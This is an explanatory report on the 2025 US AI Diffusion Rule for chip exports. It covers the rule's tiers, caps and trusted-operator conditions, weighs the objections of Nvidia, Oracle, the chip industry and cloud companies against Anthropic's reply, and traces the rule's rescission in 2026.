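# AI company and industry positions on the AI Diffusion Rule

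## What the AI Diffusion Rule required and what became of it

The AI Diffusion Rule was a US export regulation that the Biden administration issued in its last days in office, in January 2025. It required a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country and capped how many most countries could buy. The chip designer Nvidia, the cloud company Oracle and the chip makers' trade body, the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), opposed it. SIA (2025) complained that the administration had drafted it "without formal industry consultation". Microsoft wanted to keep the rule's security standards and drop its caps, while the AI developer Anthropic wanted the government to keep the rule and tighten it. The government never enforced the rule and formally rescinded most of it in November 2026.

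The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, lists the goods and technology that need a licence to be exported. It also announces in advance how it will treat licence applications, for example with a "presumption of approval" or a "presumption of denial", and writes licence exceptions, which let exporters who meet set conditions ship without applying. The AI Diffusion Rule ran to 41 pages of the Federal Register because it combined all three tools.

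### From controls on China to controls everywhere

In October 2022, BIS began requiring a licence to send the most advanced AI chips, and the machines that make them, to China. It wanted to keep Chinese military and intelligence services from using the chips for weapons design, battlefield decisions and mass surveillance. A year later it extended the chip controls to more countries of concern and, in every country, to companies with a parent company in China or another state under a US arms embargo. In 2024 it added controls on high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips depend on, and created a way for foreign data centres to get approval in advance. These measures rested on the view that certain users could do harm with even a few chips. In most other countries, buyers without a parent company in an embargoed state could still order as many chips as they liked without a licence.

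The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the official text of the rule, gives two reasons why the bureau (BIS) thought existing controls were no longer enough. The first was diversion, the movement of chips to buyers barred from having them. BIS cited reports that Chinese companies had bought chips through subsidiaries in countries outside the controls. A worldwide licence requirement would show the government where chips went and who used them. The second was that developers need thousands of advanced chips, running for months, to train a leading model. BIS reasoned that it could influence where such models came from by controlling where anyone could build large clusters of chips.

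BIS also accepted that US companies might have to build some of those clusters abroad, and that much of the benefit of AI would depend on foreign users having chips. The White House fact sheet that accompanied the rule, *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), described the aim as making sure "the world's AI runs on American rails". Most of the rule's complexity comes from trying to do both.

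### The licence requirement and how BIS counted chips

The basic provision was short. Anyone sending an advanced chip to any destination would need a licence unless an exception applied. BIS decided which chips were advanced, and how many a buyer could have, with a measure called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate, in trillions per second, of an operation that multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The formula doubles this rate because the industry counts each multiply-and-add as two operations, so "2 × MacTOPS" is normally the speed listed on the chip's data sheet. Bit length is the size of the numbers the chip multiplies. Including it puts different kinds of arithmetic on one scale. For example, a chip that does 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and one that does 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers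 both come to 4,800 TPP.

That figure was also the main threshold. A data centre chip needed a licence if it had 4,800 TPP or more, or if it had at least 1,600 TPP and enough performance per square millimetre of silicon. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022 that serves as the usual unit for counting computing power, does about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Multiplying that by 16 gives about 15,800 TPP, more than three times the threshold. The rule's limits of 26.9 million and 790 million TPP are therefore equivalent to about 1,700 and 50,000 H100s.

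### Three tiers of countries

The rule sorted countries into three groups, which commentators call tiers. How it treated a buyer depended on where the buyer was located and where its ultimate parent company was headquartered.

Tier 1 consisted of the United States and 18 allies: Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia, New Zealand and, in Europe, the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Sweden, Norway, Denmark and Finland. BIS chose them because their governments had measures against diversion and because it expected their companies to use AI in ways that served shared interests. Companies both located and headquartered in Tier 1 could buy chips without a licence or a limit. They had to certify once that they would not pass the chips to companies outside the group or rent those companies enough computing power to train the most advanced models.

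Tier 3 consisted of China, Macau and the other states under a US arms embargo, including Russia, Iran and North Korea. BIS already had a presumption of denial for license applications to export to these countries, and it did not change those rules.

All other countries fell into Tier 2. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, notes how mixed the group was. It included India, Israel, Singapore, Switzerland and Yemen, as well as NATO members such as Poland, Portugal and the Baltic states. The rule loosened controls for some of these countries and tightened them for others. Buyers in parts of the Middle East and Central Asia had needed a licence for any advanced chip since 2023 and now gained ways to buy some without one. Malaysia, where companies were building data centres very quickly, went from no general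 restriction to a cap.

### The country cap and the small-order exemption

BIS capped the chips it would license for each Tier 2 country at 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s. It would presume approval for applications below the cap and refuse further applications once a country reached it. The cap was a single total for 2025 to 2027, and BIS set none for later years. Chips delivered before 2025 did not count toward the cap, and chips that broke or left the country made room for new ones.

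A country's cap could be as much as doubled, to about 100,000 H100s, if its government gave Washington assurances about protecting the chips. BIS planned to list such countries in the rule. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI laws and policies, reproduces the rule's text with that list blank.

BIS set the cap in total processing performance (TPP), a measure of computing power, so a country would reach it with fewer chips as chips got faster. CSIS calculates that 50,000 H100s have the same TPP as about 22,000 of Nvidia's later B200 chips, or 13,000 of the still later GB300s. The country would have the same computing power in each case, but it would fall behind the leading developers, whose clusters BIS expected to keep growing.

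The rule's exemption for small orders, License Exception LPP, let a buyer outside Tier 3 receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. The limit applied to the buyer's ultimate parent company across all suppliers, so a buyer could not avoid it by splitting an order. The exporter had to get a signed statement that the buyer was within the limit and send BIS a copy within 30 days of shipping. It also had to notify BIS before any shipment above about 200 H100s. The exemption did not cover sales through distributors. These orders did not count against the country cap, because BIS calculated the total from the licences it granted.

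### Trusted operator status

Companies headquartered in Tier 1, which included the United States, could also seek Universal Validated End User (UVEU) authorisation, a trusted operator status, to build large data centres in Tier 2. A company applied once, and BIS undertook to decide complete applications within 30 days "as appropriate". An authorised company could deploy chips anywhere outside Tier 3 without a licence for each shipment, but had to notify BIS 180 days before sending chips to a new data centre.

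In return, the operator could place no more than 25 percent of its total AI computing power outside Tier 1, and no more than 7 percent in any one Tier 2 country. A US company also had to keep at least half of its total in the United States. A hypothetical US cloud company with the equivalent of a million H100s could place up to 250,000 of them in Tier 2 countries, with at most 70,000 in any one country.

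It also accepted 19 sets of conditions. The data centres had to meet FedRAMP High, the US government's standard for cloud services that hold its most sensitive unclassified data. They could have no windows in the server core, and they needed either round-the-clock patrols or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response. Operators had to vet staff for ties to Chinese state bodies, end their dependence on Chinese advanced chips and networking equipment, and report twice a year on where their chips were. They could not train the most advanced closed models outside Tier 1 without permission.

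A national variant (NVEU) was open to companies headquartered anywhere outside Tier 3, but each authorisation covered only one country. The rule is inconsistent on whether that country's government had to be involved. One paragraph required an arrangement between the two governments, while another provided only that the United States might seek assurances first. Each national operator's allowance rose over time, and BIS set it roughly 12 months behind the cluster size it thought the most advanced models would need.

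| Limit | TPP | Approximate H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small-order exemption, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Country cap, 2025–2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| Country cap with full increase for government assurances | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| National operator, per country, end of 2025 | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| National operator, per country, end of 2026 | 4.27 billion | 270,000 |
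| National operator, per country, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

Chips that went to either kind of approved operator did not count toward the country cap, as the Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed in the questions and answers of its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. Several national operators could also work in the same country. The cap of 50,000 H100s therefore limited only what companies without approved status could bring into a Tier 2 country under ordinary licences. A single national operator could have held more than six times as many by 2027.

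### The control on model weights

The rule also restricted the export of AI models themselves for the first time, by controlling their weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and more easily strip out its safeguards. BIS required a licence to export the weights of any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, unless the developer had published them. According to CSIS, that threshold was about ten times the scale of GPT-4 and its contemporaries. BIS used training operations as a rough proxy for capability and said it would consider better measures if they appeared.

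The rule set a presumption of denial for licences to export model weights to recipients headquartered outside Tier 1. Companies headquartered in Tier 1 could hold the weights without a licence, even in a Tier 2 country, if the facility there met the security conditions. The control also covered models trained abroad on chips subject to US export law.

The rule exempted published weights and the weights of any closed model less capable than the best published one, since there would be no reason to steal them. Customers anywhere could still use the most advanced models over the internet, because the restriction covered a model's weights, not access to its answers.

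### From leaked drafts to rescission

Drafts leaked in December 2024, and an Oracle executive had blogged about the plan by 19 December. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the rule on 13 January 2025 and published it two days later. It was an interim final rule, so it took effect at once and BIS took comments afterwards. Companies could use some of the new exceptions immediately but did not have to comply with the restrictions until 15 May 2025, and they had until January 2026 to meet the hardest security conditions. The docket listed 67 comments when the comment period ended (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

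On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule, the new administration's Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule, which it called "ill-conceived and counterproductive", and would replace it. The department sent a replacement to the White House for review in February 2026 but withdrew the replacement in March. The original rule remained in the Code of Federal Regulations throughout.

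Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, whether Commerce could rescind the rule and stop enforcing it by press release. Under the Congressional Review Act, an agency must send a new rule to Congress and the head of GAO before it takes effect, so that Congress has a chance to reject it. Commerce replied that it had only begun the process of rescinding the rule, and that choosing what to enforce was an internal matter. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision issued on 12 May, held that the rescission was not yet final, so there was nothing to review, but that Commerce had to submit its promise not to enforce the rule. That promise was a rule in its own right because it was final, applied to everyone, and suspended licensing and reporting duties that were still law.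 GAO also cited Commerce's own statement that the decision would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties".

The decision changed little in practice because GAO cannot make BIS enforce anything, as the lawyers Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026) point out in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*. But it added to existing confusion about an older requirement. Since November 2023, exporters had needed a licence to sell advanced chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in another country, such as Malaysia. The AI Diffusion Rule moved that requirement into the same paragraph as its new worldwide one. When BIS said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, exporters could not tell whether the older requirement still applied and asked for clarification.

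On 31 May 2026, more than a year after the announcement, BIS said that the licence requirement still applied to companies with a Chinese parent, wherever they were, and that the promise not to enforce covered only other buyers. It added that "bona fide" data centre operators did not have to stop using chips they already had, but it did not define "bona fide".

BIS formally ended the AI Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026 with a new interim final rule that also restricted Chinese companies' remote access to chips. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the new rule removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights. BIS kept an exception for companies that make and store chips, and kept the worldwide reach of US export law over advanced chips made abroad with American technology.

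## Why Nvidia, Oracle and the chip industry opposed country tiers and caps

Companies that make AI chips, or fill data centres with them, began objecting to the AI Diffusion Rule when drafts leaked in December 2024. They mainly argued that if Washington limited how many American chips a country could buy, that country would buy Chinese ones, and Chinese chip makers would use the money to catch up. They also objected to how BIS had sorted countries into tiers, how it would count chips against the caps, and how little it had consulted them.

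### Nvidia's statements

Nvidia had the most to lose. *Nvidia lashes out at Biden's last-minute export controls on AI chips* (Goldman, 2025) reported that the company had over 80 percent of the market for graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that most AI runs on. Nvidia had usually left public arguments about policy to its trade associations, but on 13 January 2025, the day BIS released the rule, it published a blunt statement by Ned Finkle, its vice president of government affairs.

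Finkle called the rule a "regulatory morass" that officials had "drafted in secret and without proper legislative review". He argued that it would give the government control over how American companies design and sell chips worldwide, and would weaken those companies without making the United States safer. He also praised the first Trump administration, a week before the second began. He gave no sales figures and named no foreign competitor that would benefit.

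His most specific claim was that the rule would control technology "already widely available in mainstream gaming PCs". This was true of a few very powerful graphics cards. A chip not designed or marketed for data centres fell under the rule only if it reached 4,800 TPP. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a top gaming card from 2022, does about 660 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, or roughly 5,300 TPP. Most gaming cards fall well short of the threshold. An exception called Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA) let exporters ship the cards above it without a licence to buyers outside the arms-embargoed countries. Sellers of the most powerful gaming cards would have had some conditions to check, but gamers in Tier 2 countries could still have bought the cards.

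In May 2025, days after the Commerce Department announced that it would drop the rule, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the decision "a great reversal of a wrong policy" at the Computex trade show in Taipei (transcript in Tom's Hardware, *Export control was a failure*, 2025). He said the rule had rested on the obviously false assumption that only the United States could provide AI. He argued that if the government wanted other countries to build on American technology, it should spread that technology as fast as possible, because "somebody else is more than happy to provide it".

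In the transcript, Huang's best-known remark from that day, that export control "was a failure", ends an answer about the older controls on China, including the recent ban on selling China the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to comply with earlier restrictions. A Reuters story, carried as BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia CEO praises Trump move to scrap some AI export curbs* (2025), presented the remark as a verdict on the AI Diffusion Rule. Huang's evidence for the failure was that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from nearly 95 percent to 50 percent in four years, with Chinese companies taking the rest. That is some evidence that buyers turn to local suppliers when they cannot get the best American chips. But China has its own chip industry and a government determined to build it up, and most Tier 2 countries have neither.

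### SIA's objections to the tiers and caps

The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), whose members account for 99 percent of the US chip industry by revenue, also responded on 13 January. In *SIA Statement on Biden Administration Action Imposing New Export Controls* (2025), its president, John Neuffer, warned that the rule would cede "strategic markets to our competitors". On 15 April, SIA sent BIS a more detailed 11-page comment (Semiconductor Industry Association, 2025). It filed a month before the deadline because companies would have to start complying on the day the comment period closed.

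SIA first objected that BIS had created new groups of countries. US export rules already group countries by risk, and exporters have built their compliance systems around those groups. SIA wanted BIS to use two existing groups of low-risk countries, known as A:5 and A:6, instead of the 18 allies in Tier 1. SIA found it inexplicable that "more than twenty NATO allies", such as Poland and Czechia, were in Tier 2. The correct number is 19, since 13 of NATO's 32 members, including the United States, were in Tier 1. Microsoft also objected to the treatment of Tier 2 countries.

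BIS had given general criteria for Tier 1 but did not explain how it applied them to each country. The leaked draft had included Poland and Switzerland among the trusted countries, but the published rule did not. Oracle's executive vice president, Ken Glueck, said nobody had explained the change.

SIA's second objection was that every Tier 2 country had the same cap, whatever its size, and it gave the example of India and Luxembourg. A cap of 50,000 H100s would have been one chip for every 29,000 people in India and one for about every 13 in Luxembourg. Companies with trusted operator status could have brought many more chips into India, but anyone relying on ordinary licences would have competed for the same 50,000.

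Since licences would run out once a country reached its cap, SIA also expected companies to apply early and ask for more chips than they needed, partly to shut out competitors. One large cloud company could use up a country's whole allowance. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were the most able to do this, but they also had the best reason not to, because they could apply for trusted operator status, and chips they deployed under it would not have counted toward the cap. SIA also disliked this status, which it thought would concentrate the market in a few large cloud companies.

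SIA's most technical objection was that the caps could count the same chip several times while it was being made. A chip may start as part of a silicon wafer in one country, go to a second for packaging and a third for assembly into a server. Under a separate BIS rule of January 2025, manufacturers had to presume that wafers and unpackaged chips made with advanced processes were for data centres, so each shipment could count against the cap of the country receiving it. In SIA's example, chips with 0.9 million TPP of computing power add up to 2.7 million TPP because three countries each count them once. Countries that package chips for the rest of the world could reach their caps without gaining any computing power. Some manufacturers would not know what number to report, because the separate rule also barred them from relying on specifications from chip designers BIS had not approved.

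BIS had partly addressed this double counting by including an exception in the AI Diffusion Rule for companies developing, producing or storing chips (License Exception ACM). Shipments under the exception would not have counted toward the cap. SIA replied that the exception was too narrow because it left out repair, refurbishment and maintenance. The double counting would therefore have affected part of the supply chain, and BIS could have fixed it by widening the exception.

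### The trade associations' letters and the lack of consultation

On 20 December 2024, before the rule was published, SIA, TechNet, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) and the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA) wrote to the White House chief of staff and the national security adviser. In the letter, SIIA's *Proposed Export Controls on Advanced AI Chips and Compute Framework* (2024), the five groups predicted that countries in Asia, Latin America and the Middle East would see the caps as an attempt to hold them back and turn to Chinese suppliers. The groups also doubted that BIS had the staff to run a worldwide licensing system.

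They also expected that exporters would have to add up global sales, including those of foreign competitors, to know whether a country had reached its cap. Under the published rule, BIS would keep that count. Sellers using the small-order exemption had to know what a buyer had received from other suppliers, but they could rely on the buyer's signed statement. TechNet still repeated the complaint in March 2025, two months after publication.

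The associations' complaint about process had more substance. The government had learned what companies thought of the rule mainly from their reactions to leaks. Karen Freifeld of Reuters reported that in early January ITI, which represents Amazon, Microsoft and Meta among others, asked the commerce secretary in a letter not to issue the rule at the last minute. On the day BIS published the rule, six associations, including SIA and the National Association of Manufacturers, protested to President Biden in a letter published as NFTC's *Export Controls Rulemaking* (2025). They wrote that BIS had neither published a proposal for comment nor consulted industry and academia, and that it was leaving the next administration to deal with any mistakes. CCIA (2025) added that without a comment period nobody outside government could properly analyse the rule's effects.

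The five associations also objected that officials had labelled the rule "not economically significant". Under an executive order then in force, a rule counted as significant if its expected effect on the economy reached $200 million a year, and the associations argued that classifying the rule as significant would have required public participation. A rule that limited AI chip sales to most of the world would easily pass that threshold, since a few thousand H100s cost more than $100 million.

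BIS could legally skip the comment period. Congress has exempted export controls from the general requirement to publish a proposal first, partly because advance notice gives buyers time to stockpile. BIS did take comments before companies had to comply with the main restrictions, and it followed the same procedure for the November 2026 rule. Still, if BIS had taken comments before publication, manufacturers could have pointed out problems such as the double counting that SIA described.

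The associations wanted to keep parts of the rule. In its *Letter to Secretary Lutnick on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), TechNet asked the new commerce secretary to keep the licence-free treatment of close allies, the manufacturing exception and the flexibility for small purchases. It also proposed that countries sign security agreements with Washington in return for more chips. The rule already offered something similar, although a government's assurances could at most double its country's cap.

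### Oracle's argument that buyers would turn to China

Glueck made the fullest case that caps would help China. He wrote three blog posts for Oracle. The first two, from 19 December 2024 and 5 January 2025, address the leaked draft, and only the third, from 4 February 2025, addresses the published rule. The draft listed 20 trusted countries, two more than the published rule. According to Glueck, it also gave companies 60 days to comply, half as long as the published rule did.

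Glueck (2024), in *Flood the Zone or Circle the Wagons*, argued that a buyer who cannot get the fastest AI chips can link together a larger number of slower ones, because training or running a model involves a huge number of small calculations that many chips can do at once. He called this "Mario's Law", after the video games that GPUs were once mainly used for. He expected Huawei and other Chinese companies to offer capped countries large numbers of slower chips at prices that Beijing would subsidise. He cited telecoms equipment as a precedent, where Huawei won much of the world market, and most of Africa's, with cheap and complete systems.

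In his February post *America Last?*, Glueck (2025) added that sales to capped countries would give Chinese chip makers revenue they now had to get from the state. He also cited R1, a model the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, as proof that developers could do well with weaker chips. But DeepSeek had trained its models on Nvidia chips, so R1 was evidence that skilled engineers could get more out of limited American hardware, and it gave buyers little indication of whether Huawei's hardware could replace it.

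Glueck's argument is also hard to reconcile with his support for controls on China. He wrote that existing controls had frustrated Beijing's attempt to make its own advanced chips, and he wanted to deny China the latest GPUs. Those controls would achieve little if buyers could easily make up for weaker chips by adding more, but if they couldn't, Tier 2 countries would also find Chinese chips a poor substitute. The two positions are consistent only if Chinese chips are good enough to sell abroad but not good enough, or not plentiful enough, to close the gap with the United States.

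Glueck (2025) wrote in *Export Control Diffusion Confusion* that the rule would "shrink the global chip market for U.S. firms by 80 percent". He showed no calculation, and his footnote only links to a *Wall Street Journal* article. The figure may come from counting countries, since his February post puts about 143 of some 185 countries, or 77 percent, in Tier 2. A country count would be a poor measure of the market, because countries buy very different numbers of chips and the United States, home to the largest buyers, had no cap.

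The 80 percent figure is not credible as an estimate of lost sales. For sales to fall that far, Tier 2 countries would have had to account for at least 80 percent of the market and then stop buying almost entirely, but the caps let each of them keep buying. Chips were also scarce in early 2025, so Nvidia could probably have sold elsewhere many of the chips it could not send to Tier 2 countries.

### Anthropic's reply on Huawei's chips

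In its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), submitted to BIS on 29 April, Anthropic disputed the prediction about Chinese suppliers, arguing that China could not make enough good chips to replace the United States as a supplier. The table gives Anthropic's figures. A teraflop is a trillion operations per second, measured here on 16-bit numbers.

| Chip | Year | Teraflops | Power (watts) | Teraflops per watt |
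|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 2020 | 312 | 400 | 0.78 |
| Huawei Ascend 910 | 2019 | 320 | 350 | 0.91 |
| Nvidia GB200 | 2024 | 2,500 | 1,200 | 2.08 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 2024 | 780 | 750 | 1.04 |

Huawei started slightly ahead in efficiency but then fell behind. Its chips did 14 percent more work per watt in 2024 than in 2019, while Nvidia's improved by 167 percent from 2020 to 2024. A buyer would need about 3.2 Ascend 910Cs (2,500 ÷ 780) to match one GB200. Together they would use about 2,400 watts, twice as much as the GB200. This assumes that the chips lose no speed when they work together, which favors Huawei.

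By the same figures, a Tier 2 country that had reached its cap and wanted another 790 million TPP would need about 20,000 GB200s, drawing 24 megawatts, or about 63,000 Ascend 910Cs, drawing 47 megawatts. The extra 23 megawatts would cost money every year, but a country able to build large data centres could probably supply the power. Huang made a similar point about the H20 ban, saying that power was cheap and land plentiful in China, and that buyers would "use two chips", or four, if one was not enough. Anthropic itself acknowledged that Huawei had nominally matched or beaten Nvidia's complete systems, even though it could not match the individual chips. Glueck was right on the narrow point that more weak chips can equal fewer strong ones.

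Supply was the harder problem for Huawei. Anthropic, citing CSIS, reported that only 20 percent of Huawei's Ascend 910B chips were free of manufacturing defects, a share that had not improved between 2020 and 2025. Anthropic expected US controls on chip-making machines to keep progress slow. Huawei would have had to supply 63,000 chips to each country that wanted to double its allowance, while Chinese AI companies were themselves short of chips.

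Anthropic also argued that the software for Chinese chips lagged far behind, and that DeepSeek reportedly thought a workable alternative to American hardware and software was years away. Huang disagreed about the long run and considered China's software engineers as good as any in the world. But good engineers would have needed time to match what Nvidia had spent two decades building, and the caps ran only to the end of 2027.

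### Huawei's exports and Nvidia's sales since 2025

The caps never took effect, so nobody can observe what capped countries would have done. Later sales show only how attractive Chinese chips were to countries that could still buy American chips.

By late 2026, Huawei was trying to sell AI chips abroad, with little success. In June, Patrick (2026) reported in *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says* that the company was still only considering Latin America. In September, it was exploring Malaysia and Egypt, and its chips still trailed Nvidia's best, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026).

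Malaysia was the most advanced case. In September 2026, Bloomberg's *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (2026) reported that the government was leaning toward Huawei for a $494 million project to keep national data under its own control. The chip under consideration was the Ascend 910C, the one in Anthropic's comparison. Telecompaper's *Malaysia considers using Huawei chips for USD 494 million national AI project* said a purchase would be the first known case of a foreign government choosing Chinese AI chips over American ones. Wang's *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud* (2026) noted that the government had not yet announced a decision.

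The Malaysian project partly supports both sides. Glueck and the associations were right that a Tier 2 government might accept a slower Chinese chip. But Malaysia was considering Huawei when no cap was in force, so independence from American suppliers, or a better price, may matter more than how many American chips a country can get. And if it took until late 2026 for one government to come close to such a purchase, Huawei probably could not have supplied dozens of capped countries in 2025.

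Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) reports that Nvidia's revenue was $115.8 billion in the quarter to 25 October 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier. Data centres accounted for $107.6 billion of it, more than 200 times the budget of the Malaysian project. These totals show that Chinese competition had not held back Nvidia's sales overall, but they include sales in the United States, so they cannot show how much of the growth depended on Tier 2 countries remaining uncapped.

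China was the exception. Nvidia's forecast for the following quarter assumed no revenue from data centre computing chips there, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Huawei's Eric Xu claimed that the company's Ascend chips now outsold Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026), though Huawei conceded that figures for Nvidia's share were hard to collect. Chinese buyers did switch, as Huang had warned, but they had faced far tighter limits than the AI Diffusion Rule set for Tier 2.

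The November 2026 rule may provide a closer test. It added licence requirements for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, all former Tier 2 countries, according to Morrison Foerster. It exempts qualifying buyers with headquarters or a parent company in the United States, so local companies and governments still need a licence. Huawei is looking for customers in at least two of the affected regions.

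## What cloud companies objected to and what Microsoft wanted to keep

A cloud company installs AI chips in data centres and rents out the computing power. The country caps threatened large American cloud companies less than they threatened Nvidia, because BIS would not count an approved operator's chips against a country's cap. The cloud companies cared more about the conditions for approval, which Oracle considered unworkable. Microsoft wanted BIS to keep the security standards and drop the numerical limits.

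### What a trusted operator had to do

BIS's rule would have required a US company with trusted operator status to keep at least 50 percent of its advanced computing power in the United States, no more than 25 percent outside Tier 1, and no more than 7 percent in any one Tier 2 country. The total would have included every advanced chip owned by the company, its parent companies and its subsidiaries.

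Because these limits were shares of a total, a company at a limit could add chips in the restricted area only if it also added chips elsewhere. At the 50 percent limit, it needed one new chip in the United States for each new chip abroad. At the 25 percent limit, it needed three in Tier 1 for each one in Tier 2. A company with 7 percent of its computing power in India would have had to add about 13 chips elsewhere for each new chip it sent there.

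The company also took on continuing duties. Every February and August it had to send BIS a count of its chips at each site, including any it had lost, broken or resold. An independent assessor had to certify its security once a year, and BIS could audit its records and buildings. It had to give 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries, and BIS could then require a licence for the move. A company that broke the conditions could lose its status in one country or worldwide.

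### Oracle's arithmetic

Oracle's Ken Glueck objected to the combined effect of the 25 percent and 7 percent limits. A company that puts the full 7 percent in each Tier 2 country it enters reaches the 25 percent limit after 3.57 countries (25 ÷ 7). Glueck wrote that the rule therefore shrank 143 countries "down to three and a half" and that most of the world would get no chips from trusted operators.

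The division is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because seven percent was a ceiling and a company could put less in each country and serve more of them. One with the equivalent of a million H100s could have placed 10,000 in each of 25 countries. Spread evenly over all 143, its allowance would have been about 1,750 H100s per country, roughly what the small-order exemption allowed a single buyer each year. Each operator also had its own 25 percent, and Glueck himself expected Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and others to apply. The limits would still have kept any operator from building very large clusters, relative to its size, in more than three Tier 2 countries, as BIS intended.

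Glueck also pointed out that the limits could restrict the allies. A US operator that used its full 25 percent in Tier 2 would have only 25 percent left for the 18 allied countries to compete for. This is true of US operators, but a French or Japanese company could still have bought as many chips as it liked for use at home.

Glueck's better objection was to using percentages at all. He argued that a given number of chips in a country is either a danger or it isn't, yet the rule let a company send more chips abroad whenever it installed more in the United States, even if the American ones only ran video games. If the worry is diversion, he is right, since owning 930,000 chips elsewhere doesn't make 70,000 chips in one country harder to smuggle. But BIS also wanted to influence where companies trained the most advanced models. In BIS's press release *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory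 Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), national security adviser Jake Sullivan said the rule "ensures frontier AI training infrastructure remains in the United States and closely allied countries". A percentage limit suits that aim better than a fixed number because it keeps most of each company's capacity in those countries however fast the industry grows.

How much the limits would have hurt a company depended on where it already had its chips. In *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) used the research firm SemiAnalysis's tracking of individual data centres to estimate that all the major US cloud companies would keep well over half their computing power in the United States for the next few years, and safely more than 75 percent in Tier 1. They wrote that Microsoft's plans for Malaysia would take it "right up against the line" there, presumably the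 7 percent limit, and that Oracle was "way over the limitations". Glueck gave no figures for Oracle in either of his 2025 posts. If the estimate was right, Oracle would have had to move chips, build much more in Tier 1 or give up the status, while its larger rivals could have carried on almost as planned.

### Could a foreign data centre meet FedRAMP High?

Glueck's most serious charge was that the status, BIS's permit for building data centres abroad, was impossible to use. To qualify, operators had to meet FedRAMP High, the US government's cloud security standard. He wrote that no data centre abroad met it, because one of its controls, SA-9(5), requires a location under US jurisdiction.

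The rule required data centres to comply with NIST 800-53, the government's general catalogue of security controls, in a way "consistent with the security requirements associated with FedRAMP High", but it stopped short of requiring FedRAMP High certification. FedRAMP's location requirement is also narrower than Glueck suggested. It applies to "all federal customer data", and a data centre in Warsaw that serves Polish banks holds none. Glueck himself had written a month earlier, in his January post, that FedRAMP High mandates "U.S. locations for storage of U.S. government data".

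So the claim of impossibility was probably wrong, though the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had given some grounds for it. Its published answers to questions referred to "compliance with FedRAMP High" without the qualifying words. Only firms that had certified a cloud company under FedRAMP High could sign the yearly certificates, and a cautious firm might have applied the standard as written. BIS could have resolved the ambiguity with a sentence of guidance saying that SA-9(5) did not apply to commercial data.

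Oracle's complaint about cost is more convincing. Glueck wrote that thousands of commercial data centres, including most of those in the United States, did not meet FedRAMP High and had no reason to. He argued that upgrading them would "fundamentally change the economics" of building data centres, but he did not estimate the cost. Oracle had been through the FedRAMP High process and knew what it involved. BIS gave operators until January 2026 to meet the main security conditions, which left little time to refit buildings and vet staff in dozens of countries.

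He also doubted that the security was necessary. A cloud company owns its chips and knows where they are, and he saw no threat in chips that run a bank's fraud checks or a national health system. That is a fair response to the fear of smuggling, but there were two other risks, remote use and theft of model weights. Patel and colleagues reported that Chinese companies such as ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had unrestricted access to advanced chips abroad by renting them.

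Much of the security text dealt with such theft. Operators had to keep the weights of the most advanced models on machines that held no other organisation's data, and limit how fast data could leave through each connection to those machines. If a connection was fast enough to copy out the whole model within six months, the operator could offer only a narrow, closely reviewed interface on that connection. For a model with a terabyte of weights, that would apply to any connection faster than about 63 kilobytes a second. These precautions make sense for a data centre that stores an advanced model, but the physical and general security conditions also covered an operator's other data centres. BIS could have met part of Oracle's objection by setting a lower standard for sites without such models.

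### Whether the status favoured the largest companies

The Semiconductor Industry Association told BIS that trusted operator status "appears to be designed to create a global oligopoly" of a few large cloud companies, at the expense of smaller American ones. The percentage caps support the complaint about the status's effect. A company with a million H100s could have placed 70,000 in one Tier 2 country, more than the 50,000 available there to all buyers using ordinary licences combined. A company with 20,000 H100s could have placed only 1,400 there, fewer than it could already buy each year under the small-order exemption. The smaller company would also have had to spread the cost of audits and guards over far fewer chips.

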